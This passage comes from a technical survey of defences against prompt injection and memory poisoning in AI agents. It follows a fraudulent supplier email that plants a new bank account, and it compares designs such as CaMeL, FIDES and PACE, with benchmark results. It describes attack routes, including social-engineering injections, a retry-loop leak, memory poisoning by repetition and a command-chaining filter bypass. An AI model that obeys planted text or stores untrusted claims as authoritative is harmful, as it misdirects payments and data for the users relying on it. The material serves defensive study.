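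Sometimes the agent needs to act on something it learned from an untrusted source, for example when the supplier really does change banks. Endorsement is a deliberate step that raises the trust level of a piece of data. A colleague might phone the supplier, using a number from the company's own records, and confirm the new account. The account number's provenance should then include both the original email and the colleague's confirmation. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a trusted person can endorse a claim just by repeating it, because the agent then has a trusted source for it.

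Endorsement is a deliberate exception to noninterference. Once the colleague has confirmed the number that arrived by email, it can determine where the money goes, so the protection depends on the phone call being reliable. Garby and colleagues therefore make endorsement an explicit command that an auditor can find in the program, and prove that raising data's integrity this way doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. *APPA* (2026) limits a related step, in which software labels data that arrived without a label. The label can't exceed a ceiling declared in advance, which prevents an unreliable classifier from turning a stranger's text into trusted data.

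An endorsement should be as narrow as possible. The colleague confirmed only one account number, so the endorsement shouldn't cover the rest of the email, which might include a request to send future invoices to a new address. The endorsement also has to come from outside the model. Otherwise, an agent like the one in Dwyer's collection, which treated its own question as the user's approval, could endorse anything.

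Even a real person's approval offers weak protection if the model writes the question. After reading the fraudulent email, the agent might ask the employee to "confirm the routine update to the supplier's details", which is the wording the thief would want. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in declassification, the equivalent step for secrets, where software decides to release protected information. Its system uses a language model to judge whether a message would reveal protected records, but runs that model outside the agent's conversation, where the attacker's framing can't reach it. For the invoice, the software could write the question from the stored beliefs and their labels: "Pay the account ending in 9082? This number came from an email. The ledger has 4417."

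## Checking source labels before an agent acts

Software that keeps its own source labels can use them to block a payment, as well as to word an honest question for the employee. It can read the labels on a proposed payment and refuse to send the money, whatever the model believes. Several research groups have built agents in which ordinary code checks each call the model makes to its tools and decides whether it may run. A planted instruction can then have no effect even if it completely fools the model. But the same code also blocks some legitimate work, and the amount varies considerably between designs.

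### Two models and a controller

The simplest design, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), uses two models. A privileged model talks to the user and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. The controller, an ordinary program that connects them, runs the tools, stores the results as variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

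If the employee asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model directs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and shows VAR2 to the employee at the privileged model's command. An instruction in the email might corrupt the summary, but it can't reach a model that could act on it. The privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can check it, as with a category from a fixed list.

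Now suppose the employee asks the agent to pay the supplier using the bank details in its latest email. The privileged model calls for the account number to be extracted from VAR1, receives the name VAR2, and orders a payment to VAR2. The email can't add a step to this plan, but it can supply the number 9082, and the controller will send the money to that account. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them. Their example was an agent that looks up Bob's email address in meeting notes and sends him a document.

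Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, it makes the assistant worse to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

### CaMeL: a plan first, then a label on every value

Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels to the values. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, walks through the design. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before the agent has read anything else. For the request to use the bank details in the email, the program might be:

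```
email = get_latest_email(supplier)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
amount = get_invoice_amount(supplier)
pay(account, amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and records which values each new value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that checks plans with temporal logic, the label on each value lists its sources and who may read it. Before a tool runs, the tool's policy checks the proposed call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or denies the call.

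The company's payment policy might require the account number to come only from the ledger. In the program above, "account" came from an email, so the interpreter would stop the payment or ask the employee to approve it. If the employee had asked the agent to pay the latest invoice, the privileged model would probably have planned to take the account number from the ledger, and the fraudulent email would not have affected the payment.

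The program can require the quarantined model to return a particular type of value, such as an email address. This prevents the model from returning a paragraph of instructions, but the value can still be false. For example, 9082 passes as an account number even if it is the wrong one. The split also helps privacy, because the privileged model never receives the results of tools. A company could run that model in the cloud and use a smaller one on its own computers to read the mail.

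Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into text made the value trusted. They also found a leak in the ordinary Python loop that reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. An attacker who can make the loop repeat can extract the whole secret. The interpreter can't prevent this because the loop runs outside it.

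### FIDES: hiding only what would spoil the context

If the model writes its plan in advance, it can't change the plan in response to results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model choose one step at a time and keeps its context trusted by hiding selected results from it.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result, so

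{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The software can label each field of a tool result separately. For the fraudulent email, it might mark the time of arrival as trusted, and the subject and body as untrusted. FIDES shows the model the time but replaces the subject and body with variable names, because reading their text would make the whole context untrusted. The model can still pass these variables to other tools. If the context is already untrusted, FIDES leaves the text visible, because hiding it would achieve nothing.

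Before each call, the software applies two rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if

ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = trusted,

where ℓ(f) is the label of the context in which the model chose the tool f, and ℓ(a₁) to ℓ(aₙ) are the labels of the values it passes. The other rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. A developer can relax the first rule for particular arguments. A message tool, for example, might need a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

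When the model needs the contents of a hidden variable to choose its next step, FIDES lets it query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the invoice agent might check whether the email mentions a change of bank details and allow only yes or no. An attacker can control that answer, but it carries just one bit, and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. The attacker could still use the one bit to delay a payment, but not to name an account. The FIDES experiments didn't include this feature because few of the test tasks needed it.

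They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings and plants instructions in the data the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its rules let through 21, and with the rules it let through none. An ordinary agent with the same rules also let through none, so hiding variables isn't what made FIDES safe. Its benefit is that the agent can do more work under the rules, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

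| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average falls from 84% to 42% when an ordinary agent gets the rules, and FIDES recovers only 8 of the 42 lost points. FIDES does better with a more capable model. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over an ordinary agent with the rules grew to 16 points. GPT-4o often mixed up the variable names or didn't ask about a variable when it needed to.

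The agent can also do a task badly without breaking a rule. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates, which were trusted, and changed the password because one payment was large. It never looked at the untrusted description, which showed what the payment was for.

### Asking less often, and ruling out bad programs

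FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the context from the start. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets it in and hides it when the next step doesn't need it. Either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores selects the relevant parts of the history. The software hides the rest and labels the next call according to what remains. The user must approve any call that breaks the policy, and every other call runs without interruption. The invoice agent could pay 4417 with the email hidden, but would have to ask before paying 9082, because it can't produce that number without the email.

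The attention scores don't reliably separate relevant text from irrelevant text. For agents based on Anthropic's Claude, 44% of the text that a tool call depended on scored below 0.2, as did most of the irrelevant text. But hiding the wrong text mainly makes the agent less useful, because the model then writes its next call without seeing that text. On AgentDojo, *RTBAS* stopped every attack that broke its policies, and the agent lost only about 2% of its usefulness under attack.

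Programmers have long used type systems to reject unsafe programs before they run. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies this to agents. Its agent acts by writing Haskell programs, and the type checker rejects any that don't fit the declared types. For the invoice agent, a developer could define a LedgerAccount type that only the ledger lookup can create, and a payment tool that accepts no other type of account. A program that tried to pay an account number taken from an email would fail the check before any money moved.

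Zhou and colleagues tried this with citations. They gave an agent a type for bibliography entries that only a computer-science database could supply, and allowed it to write only those entries to a file. The agent made 925 citations, none with an invented author, year or identifier, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 out of 1,002 wrong. In this test, the source label guarded against the model's own inventions, not an attacker. To defend against prompt injection, the researchers reused an existing Haskell library that tracks labels at run time. A subagent that reads untrusted text can still use any tools its lowered trust level allows, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model can't use tools.

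Garby and colleagues offer the strongest guarantee, because their noninterference theorem covers every program in their language, the LLMbda calculus. Its interpreter calls the model itself, and they checked their proofs about it with the Lean proof assistant. The theorem does allow untrusted data to affect whether a program finishes, and a program that breaks a policy counts as unfinished. Suppose two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of each trusted outcome in the two cases. Then

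½ · Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ · (d₁ + d₂),

where the sum is over all outcomes q, and d₁ and d₂ are the chances that each run doesn't finish. If both always finish, the right-hand side is zero, and the email can't change the odds of any payment. The theorem assumes that the developer labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools, and endorsements remain an exception to it.

They also built an agent in this language. It first tries its plan in a simulation with no untrusted data, so an error message can't carry an attacker's text into the next attempt. It then runs the plan for real. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the agent completed the task in 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed it in 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on.

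### How much of the safety comes from the labels

Planning before reading defeats many attacks by itself. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attack needed a tool that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, such as a payment tool when the user wanted a summary of recent transactions. Only the other 47 combinations tested the labels.

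Newer models also resist AgentDojo's attacks well. Zhou and colleagues ran their own agent and CaMeL with four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the 105 attacks in the Slack setting. None of the attacks succeeded, even with the label checks switched off, so switching them on brought no measurable gain in security. When there were no attacks, the checks reduced the number of tasks completed, out of 21, from 14–18 to 8–10 for their agent and from 13–17 to 4–6 for CaMeL.

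The checks can still be useful, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and real attackers adapt. To simulate an attacker who always fools the model, the researchers replaced a subagent's entire prompt with the planted text. Without policies, their agent resisted between 58% and 84% of these attacks, depending on the model. With policies, it resisted all 735 attacks for every model, but completed only 40–48% of the users' tasks, down from 67–76%. A label check protects against attacks that fool the model, so testing it only on attacks that the model already resists shows the lost tasks but not the protection.

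The checks also make agents slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on a typical AgentDojo task. The increase can be much larger when an agent operates a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured 1.8 million input tokens with no defence, 3.0 million with CaMeL and 51.7 million with FIDES, though the defended agents had up to five attempts at each task. Zhou and colleagues' agent took about three times as long as CaMeL. Most of the overhead comes from extra model calls. According to *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), a policy that a person writes in advance adds almost no tokens.

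### Who influenced the call, and who asked for it

A label check can test whether an outsider might have influenced a tool call, and whether the user authorised what the call will do. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs both checks just before each tool runs, then tested each check separately.

The check on influence keeps a graph of how data has moved between tools during the task. Let B be the data that outsiders might have influenced, P the protected data and U the unsafe effect of the proposed call. The software looks for the cheapest set of links, C, to remove:

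minimise the total cost of C, such that no path leads from B ∪ P to U without it.

The software can remove only links in the proposed call, because it can't undo earlier calls. In principle it could remove one argument and let the rest of the call run, but in practice the best solution is nearly always to block the whole call.

To check authority, ordinary code first turns the user's request into a permission that specifies its purpose, the resources and arguments it covers, a spending limit and an expiry time. The software then compares every effect of the proposed call with that permission. The code that creates the permission reads only the user's channel, so neither the model nor anything the model reads can widen it.

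PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, across eight benchmarks and three models, and tied for lowest in another 14. On the full benchmarks, it cost at most three percentage points of usefulness compared with an undefended agent. These are the AgentDojo results, with the attack success rate for whichever group of attacks worked best against each system:

| Model | Measure | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
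|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Attacks that succeeded | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Tasks completed | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attacks that succeeded | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tasks completed | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Attacks that succeeded | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks completed | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

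The figures for rival systems need some caution. Attacks succeeded against CaMeL far more often here than in Garby and colleagues' tests, where CaMeL with its policies on stopped every attack in the runs that finished. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, more attacks succeeded against FIDES than against an undefended agent with all three models. FIDES works by blocking calls, so it shouldn't increase the number of successful attacks, and it may not have been working properly in these tests. The comparison of PACE with an undefended agent doesn't have this problem. In a small test with an attacker that adapted to the defence, 21 of 30 attacks worked on the undefended agent and none worked on PACE.

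To find out which part did the work, Li and colleagues ran 1,167 cases on Qwen-3.8-27B with every combination of the two checks and a third component, which can repair a blocked call or restore one that the user authorised:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | PASB attacks | PASB tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% | 100% |
| Influence only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 0% |
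| Authority only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Both | 0.0% | 65.2% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Both, with repair | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 100% |

The influence check stopped the AgentDojo attacks, but it also stopped nearly everything else. On PASB, another of the eight benchmarks, the agent completed no tasks with this check, which still let through nearly a third of the attacks. The authority check stopped every attack on both benchmarks and left most of the agent's usefulness intact. Li and colleagues credit it with most of the gain in security, and found no security benefit unique to the full combination. Usefulness fell more on AgentDyn, another benchmark in this subset, where the agent completed 33% of tasks with the full system, half as many as it did undefended.

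On AgentDyn, the influence check marked something to be cut in 5,842 of 6,647 logged calls (88%) because of label creep. When a label applies to that many calls, the software can't use it to decide which ones to stop.

But the authority check also depends on a source label, because the software has to tell the user's request from everything else. The result suggests that this is the most valuable label an agent has. For the invoice agent, the check would block an instruction in the email to forward the payment confirmation to a new address, because the employee never asked for that.

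Checking the employee's permission might not protect the payment. The employee did ask the agent to pay the supplier, so a payment to account 9082 looks authorised unless the permission names the account or says that the number must come from the ledger. The agent therefore still needs a label showing where the account number came from. Labelling the few values that determine where money or data goes seems much more useful than keeping a running record of everything that might have influenced the agent.

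### What products do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a coarser check in ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the most effective attacks had come to resemble social engineering. One from 2025, written as a friendly email about a company restructuring, told the recipient's assistant that it was fully authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests. Filters tend to miss such messages because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie.

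OpenAI looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. Its Safe Url mechanism detects when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to proceed. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that asks the user for consent before any unexpected communication.

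Safe Url guards against secrets leaking out, so it would do little about the invoice, where the danger is the account number coming in. OpenAI also compares an agent to a customer-service worker. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker, so it limits the refunds the worker can give. A company could similarly limit payments to new accounts without tracking where any information came from.

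Other products restrict what an agent can touch. Google's Chrome limits which websites its agent can read or change. Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands in a sandbox and compares their text with a list of permitted and forbidden patterns. Zhou and colleagues point out that such matching is fragile. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code meant that when users chained several commands together, only the first was checked. Unlike pattern matching, a check on the source of a command's arguments doesn't depend on how the command is worded.

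### Four limits, and the replies to them

Some tasks can't be done without obeying untrusted text. A user may ask the agent to read a bill and pay it as the bill instructs, and any rule strict enough to block payment of a forged bill will also block payment of a real one. For 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. FIDES failed many banking tasks for this reason.

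Garby and colleagues let the model write endorsements into its plan before it reads anything untrusted. When the user says to follow a file, the model can mark the file's contents as trusted. Without endorsements, one of their models completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36, and another completed 26 instead of 31. But both successful attacks on their agent exploited this kind of trust. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. The researchers think information-flow control can't prevent this, and note that CaMeL's designers also excluded it from their threat model. That seems fair, though this is the most important kind of attack for an accounts department to prevent.

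False information can also get through in actions that the policy allows. If the employee asks for a summary of the mailbox, an email can trick the quarantined model into leaving something out, and no rule forbids sending the employee a summary. The FIDES paper says a stricter policy could require the tool's arguments to be trusted, as well as the choice of tool. That would protect the account number, but it can't work for summarising a stranger's email, because the email itself is untrusted. A stricter policy also wouldn't catch the employee's mistaken due date, because that date counts as trusted.

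Most of these systems ask the user to decide hard cases, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Willison says they end up saying yes to everything, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Zhong and colleagues reply that labels reduce the number of requests, since the software can approve every call that clearly follows the policy. A user is more likely to answer carefully if the agent asks once a week, about a payment to a new account, than if it asks before every tool call.

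Every check relies on labels that somebody assigned when the data came in. FIDES's designers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels matched the attacks perfectly, but no company knows in advance which fields attackers will use. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, while Li and colleagues assume that an attacker may have written them. CaMeL's privileged model treats everything the user types as trusted, including text pasted from elsewhere. Mail servers can verify a sender's domain, and FIDES's designers suggest that software could upgrade a document's label after scanning it for planted instructions, but they warn that relying on such scans weakens the guarantee.

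None of this helps if a clerk believes the fraudulent email and types 9082 into the ledger. The number then has the label "observed (ledger)", and a policy that requires an account from the ledger will let the payment through.

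## Keeping the source with a belief in long-term memory

An agent with long-term memory can make the clerk's mistake on its own if it saves the number 9082 in June without its source and reads the note back in July. A check before payment can use only the source label stored in memory, so the agent has to keep that label with the number for months, through several rewrites of the note.

### Where the source gets lost

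Few agents keep every conversation in their working input, because the text would soon outgrow it. Instead, a model extracts the statements that seem worth keeping, summarises them and merges them with what the agent has already stored. In a later session, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant. The email might go through these steps as follows:

| Step | What the invoice agent has afterwards |
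|---|---|
| Read | A tool result containing an email about a change of bank |
| Extract | "According to an email, the supplier's account has changed to 9082" |
| Summarise | "The supplier's account has changed to 9082" |
| Merge | "The supplier's account ends in 9082", in place of the entry for 4417 |
| Retrieve | The same sentence, in the input for July's session |

A model asked for short notes will easily cut the words "according to an email", leaving the note without its source. Merging notes then removes the number that could have exposed the fraud. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes how several competing systems lose this kind of information. Mem0 has a model compare each new statement with similar stored ones and decide whether to add, update or delete an entry, and an update leaves no record of the old value. Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them,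 so nobody can trace an entry back to its source.

Retrieval can also move text into a different role. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. A sentence saved from a tool result, which has no authority, then returns in the role with the most authority.

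In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a statement gains authority when it is stored in memory. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something directly, and in the other, the same statement comes only from a tool, a third party or the assistant. Seven language models then wrote memories of these conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some statements were stored with more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it stored none of the statements the user hadn't made.

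On average, the models left out 74.0% of those statements, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored only 8.2% with their limits intact. So about two-thirds of the statements they stored had too much authority. With one simple set of instructions, the share stored with too much authority was 21.6%, and it rose to 55.8% when the researchers told the models which statement to keep. When the instructions also told the models to preserve who said it, how sure the speaker was and whether the user had endorsed it, the share fell to 9.9%, with almost as many statements stored. Better instructions prevent most of these errors, but an attacker needs only one of those that remain.

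### Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text that an agent saves and later relies on. The attacker has to get the text in only once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the model's input each time it takes effect. The passage of time also helps the attacker, much as it does in the sleeper effect, because the agent can keep the claim after losing its link to the source.

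Dash and colleagues identify four ways planted text can get into an agent's long-term memory. The text can contain an explicit command to remember something. It can match a standing instruction in the system prompt, such as one to save relevant information. It can be present when the software compresses the conversation to save space, or it can be part of a task that the agent turns into a reusable procedure.

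Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks, which they tried on two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, both running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could write web pages, emails and documents but couldn't edit the memory or pose as the user. Averaged over the types of attack, 34% of attempts got the attacker's instruction into OpenClaw's memory, and 67% got it into HERMES's. Of the stored entries, 17% affected OpenClaw's actions in a later session, and 65% affected HERMES's. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

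Much of the difference comes from how the agents use memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory automatically, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests it. The attack that got into HERMES most often, 85% of the time, repeated a claim in several places until the model compressing the conversation treated it as important.

The invoice email would be a less obvious attack, since it can present a false statement as ordinary business information without any command. Attacks of this type got into OpenClaw's memory 8% of the time and into HERMES's 65%. Filters built for prompt injection mostly miss them. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with visible signs, such as a command to remember, but 43% of those without. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

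Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of each entry when the agent writes it, but didn't test this. In many of their cases, the planted text reached the agent in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. The attacks' overall success rates suggest that the label often fails to keep planted text out of memory, and it can't help later unless the agent stores it with the text.

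### Memories that keep more than the claim

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, sort an agent's memories by kind. Their system, Hindsight, has separate stores for facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, its opinions, and summaries of people and things. Each memory is a record

f = (u, b, t, v, τₛ, τₑ, τₘ, ℓ, c, x).

Here u is an identifier, b is the memory bank, t is the text and v is a list of numbers used for searching. The three times mark when the event began, when it ended and when someone mentioned it. The type ℓ determines the store, c is the confidence in an opinion, from 0 to 1, and x holds other details.

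When a new fact arrives, a model judges how it bears on each related opinion, and the software adjusts the confidence by a fixed step α:

- c + α if the fact supports the opinion, up to a maximum of 1
- c − α if it weakens the opinion, down to a minimum of 0
- c − 2α if it contradicts the opinion, with the same minimum.

Hindsight keeps the agent's opinions apart from the facts behind them, but it sorts statements by what they are about, not by who made them. "The supplier's account ends in 9082" is a statement about the world, so it would probably go into the same store as the ledger's number. Zhu and Wu list Hindsight as linking facts to their sources, but its rule for updating confidence doesn't use those links. With the rule's step size, α, at 0.1, three copies of one email could raise the agent's confidence that the supplier has changed banks from 0.5 to 0.8, because the same evidence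 is counted three times. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) adds that Hindsight consults opinions and summaries before the raw facts, which is the wrong order for catching a belief that has lost its source.

Latimer and colleagues tested recall, not resistance to manipulation, so an agent that perfectly remembered the fraudulent account number would do well on a test like theirs. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, a 20-billion-parameter model answered 39.0% correctly with the entire history in its input and 83.6% with Hindsight.

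Zhu and Wu attach provenance to every item. An item x in Agent Zero Memory comes with

π(x) = ⟨o(x), t(x), ev(x)⟩,

where o is its origin, t is the time of its creation and ev points to the evidence for it. The origin is one of five values: scan, inference, document, dialogue or manual entry. The system stores raw material separately from anything a model has distilled from it. It also keeps facts from the user's own curated notes apart from inferred ones, so that a bad inference can't corrupt them. New events join a timeline and don't replace old ones, so 4417 would still be there after the email arrived.

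Answers must obey a "citation lock": the model may cite only items it has opened, and at least one cited item must support each claim. Otherwise the model should decline to answer. Software can enforce the first condition, but deciding whether an item supports a claim still takes judgement. The lock guards against invented claims but not against deceptive sources, because a forged email still counts as a source. Agent Zero Memory scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, another test of recall from long conversations.

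A tiered memory keeps the original text and links each summary to it. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one called TierMem. Its lower tier holds the whole history in pages of about 1,000 tokens that never change, and its upper tier holds short summaries, each linked to the pages behind it. A small model checks whether the summaries that match a question are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the agent reads the linked pages and can then save what it found as a new summary with its own links.

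On LoCoMo, this method answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% from summaries alone and 87.3% from always reading the original pages. It used 54% fewer input tokens than always reading the pages. Without the links, the agent had to search all the pages, and accuracy fell modestly, from 85.1% to 83.6% overall and from 81.7% to 77.5% on questions that needed the original text.

These tests don't measure manipulation either, and the links might not help in the invoice example. The summary "The supplier's account ends in 9082" looks like a complete answer, so the agent would have no reason to open the page and discover that the number came from an email. The software should probably require the agent to open the page before making a payment.

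*CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to handle the disagreement between email and ledger. Its memory system, built for analysing city records, turns each tool result into statements that carry the file, field, place, period and step they came from. It keeps unresolved conflicts visible instead of choosing one version. With this memory, eight of nine models scored clearly higher on the benchmark's 400 analysis tasks, though again nobody was trying to deceive the models.

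### The same memory with and without labels

In the second part of their study, Zhan and colleagues tested whether labels protect an agent. They gave seven models a stored claim and a task that called for using it, such as updating a customer's profile. In half the cases the user had made the claim, so the action was authorised. In the other half it had come from someone or something else, so the action was forbidden. These are the averages:

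| What accompanied the claim | Forbidden actions taken | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| A general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Its source, named in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| An authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Its source and an authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The most restrictive label of any source in the session | 5.1% | 5.1% |

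Without information about the source, the models acted on forbidden and authorised claims equally often. The general warning only made them act on claims less often. The most restrictive label had the same effect, which is another example of label creep. Only information about each claim's own source helped the models distinguish forbidden claims from authorised ones.

The authority label worked far better than naming the source in words, but it also gave the model different information. The label marked the claim as authorised, attested or unendorsed, so the model didn't have to work out what the source implied. With a phrase like "according to an email", the model has to work that out itself, and it often gets it wrong. This is a good reason for software to decide what each source may authorise and to store that decision with the source.

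The researchers also tested the whole process, from conversation to action. A model picked the message that best supported each memory, and ordinary code turned that message's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while completed authorised actions went from 139 to 140. Labels had little to do with the low completion rate, since the agent had often failed to store the claim. The test treats everything in a user message as authorised, so it doesn't cover cases where a user pastes in the fraudulent email.

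Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, got a similar result with labels that code enforces. Their records have the form

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e),

for content, source, trust level, history of changes, risk labels and whether the content came from outside. A model writes only c. The platform fills in the rest, so the words "the user confirmed this" in a memory have no effect without a recorded confirmation. Trust levels follow the join rule. Before a purchase or another high-risk action, the software looks up the trust level of the memories behind it and requires a confirmation from the user.

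In one set of 30 attacks, with memories written by Meta's Llama-3-8B, every attack succeeded against an ordinary memory. Every attack also succeeded when the memory's wording indicated its source but nothing enforced the distinction between sources. Enforcement without reliable labels stopped all 30 attacks but also blocked all 12 legitimate actions. Combining enforcement with reliable labels stopped all 30 attacks and blocked none of the legitimate actions.

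The score was perfect partly because every legitimate action in the test had a recorded confirmation and no attack did. The result also depends on those records being accurate. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations in a larger set of cases, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time.

Labels can protect what an agent believes as well as what it does. *MutMem* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers planted false passages in a memory that an agent used to answer questions. When the software ignored the memory's labels, planted passages reached the top five search results for 94 of 100 questions, and the agent gave the attacker's answer to 55 of 98. In the three versions that used the labels, it gave the attacker's answer no more than once. Accuracy was 71% before the attack, 40% under attack with the labels ignored, and 65% under attack in one of the versions that used them.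 The memory and its labels were identical throughout, so the improvement came from using the labels.

*MemLineage* (2026) extends source labels to beliefs that a model derives from other memories. Its software signs each label to prevent tampering and refuses sensitive actions whose justification traces back to an untrusted entry. Of the configurations compared, only MemLineage stopped every attack on three simulated workloads.

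### Withdrawing a belief when its support fails

When a source turns out to be false, the agent has to give up the beliefs that depended on it and keep the rest. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a program that does this, called a truth maintenance system. It stores one or more justifications with each belief, and each justification lists the beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" if none does. A justification can also require some belief to be out, which lets the program keep a default belief until something overrides it.

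Suppose the invoice agent has accepted the email as genuine, and the accounts department then discovers the fraud. The agent's beliefs change like this:

| Belief | Justification | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email is genuine | Assumed | In | Out |
| The ledger lists 4417 | Observed | In | In |
| The account has changed to 9082 | The email is genuine | In | Out |
| The invoice is for £1,240 | The email is genuine, or the ledger's amounts add up to £1,240 | In | In |
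| Pay £1,240 to 9082 | The account has changed, and the invoice is for £1,240 | In | Out |
| Pay £1,240 to 4417 | The ledger lists 4417, the invoice is for £1,240, and "the account has changed" is out | Out | In |

The program starts with the email and works through the beliefs that depend on it. The change of account had no other justification, so it goes out, and so does the payment to 9082. The amount stays in because it still has another justification. With the change of account out, the last justification now holds, and the agent goes back to paying 4417. It could not do this if it had overwritten 4417 when the email arrived.

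Doyle's program also prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. An agent could otherwise summarise the email, treat the summary as confirmation of the new account number, and keep both after the email was gone.

In 1986 Johan de Kleer proposed storing, for each belief, every minimal set of assumptions that would be enough to support it. Let E stand for "the email is genuine" and L for "the ledger is right". The change of account has the single set {E}, while the amount has two, {E} and {L}. The payment to 9082 needs both beliefs, so the program combines their sets:

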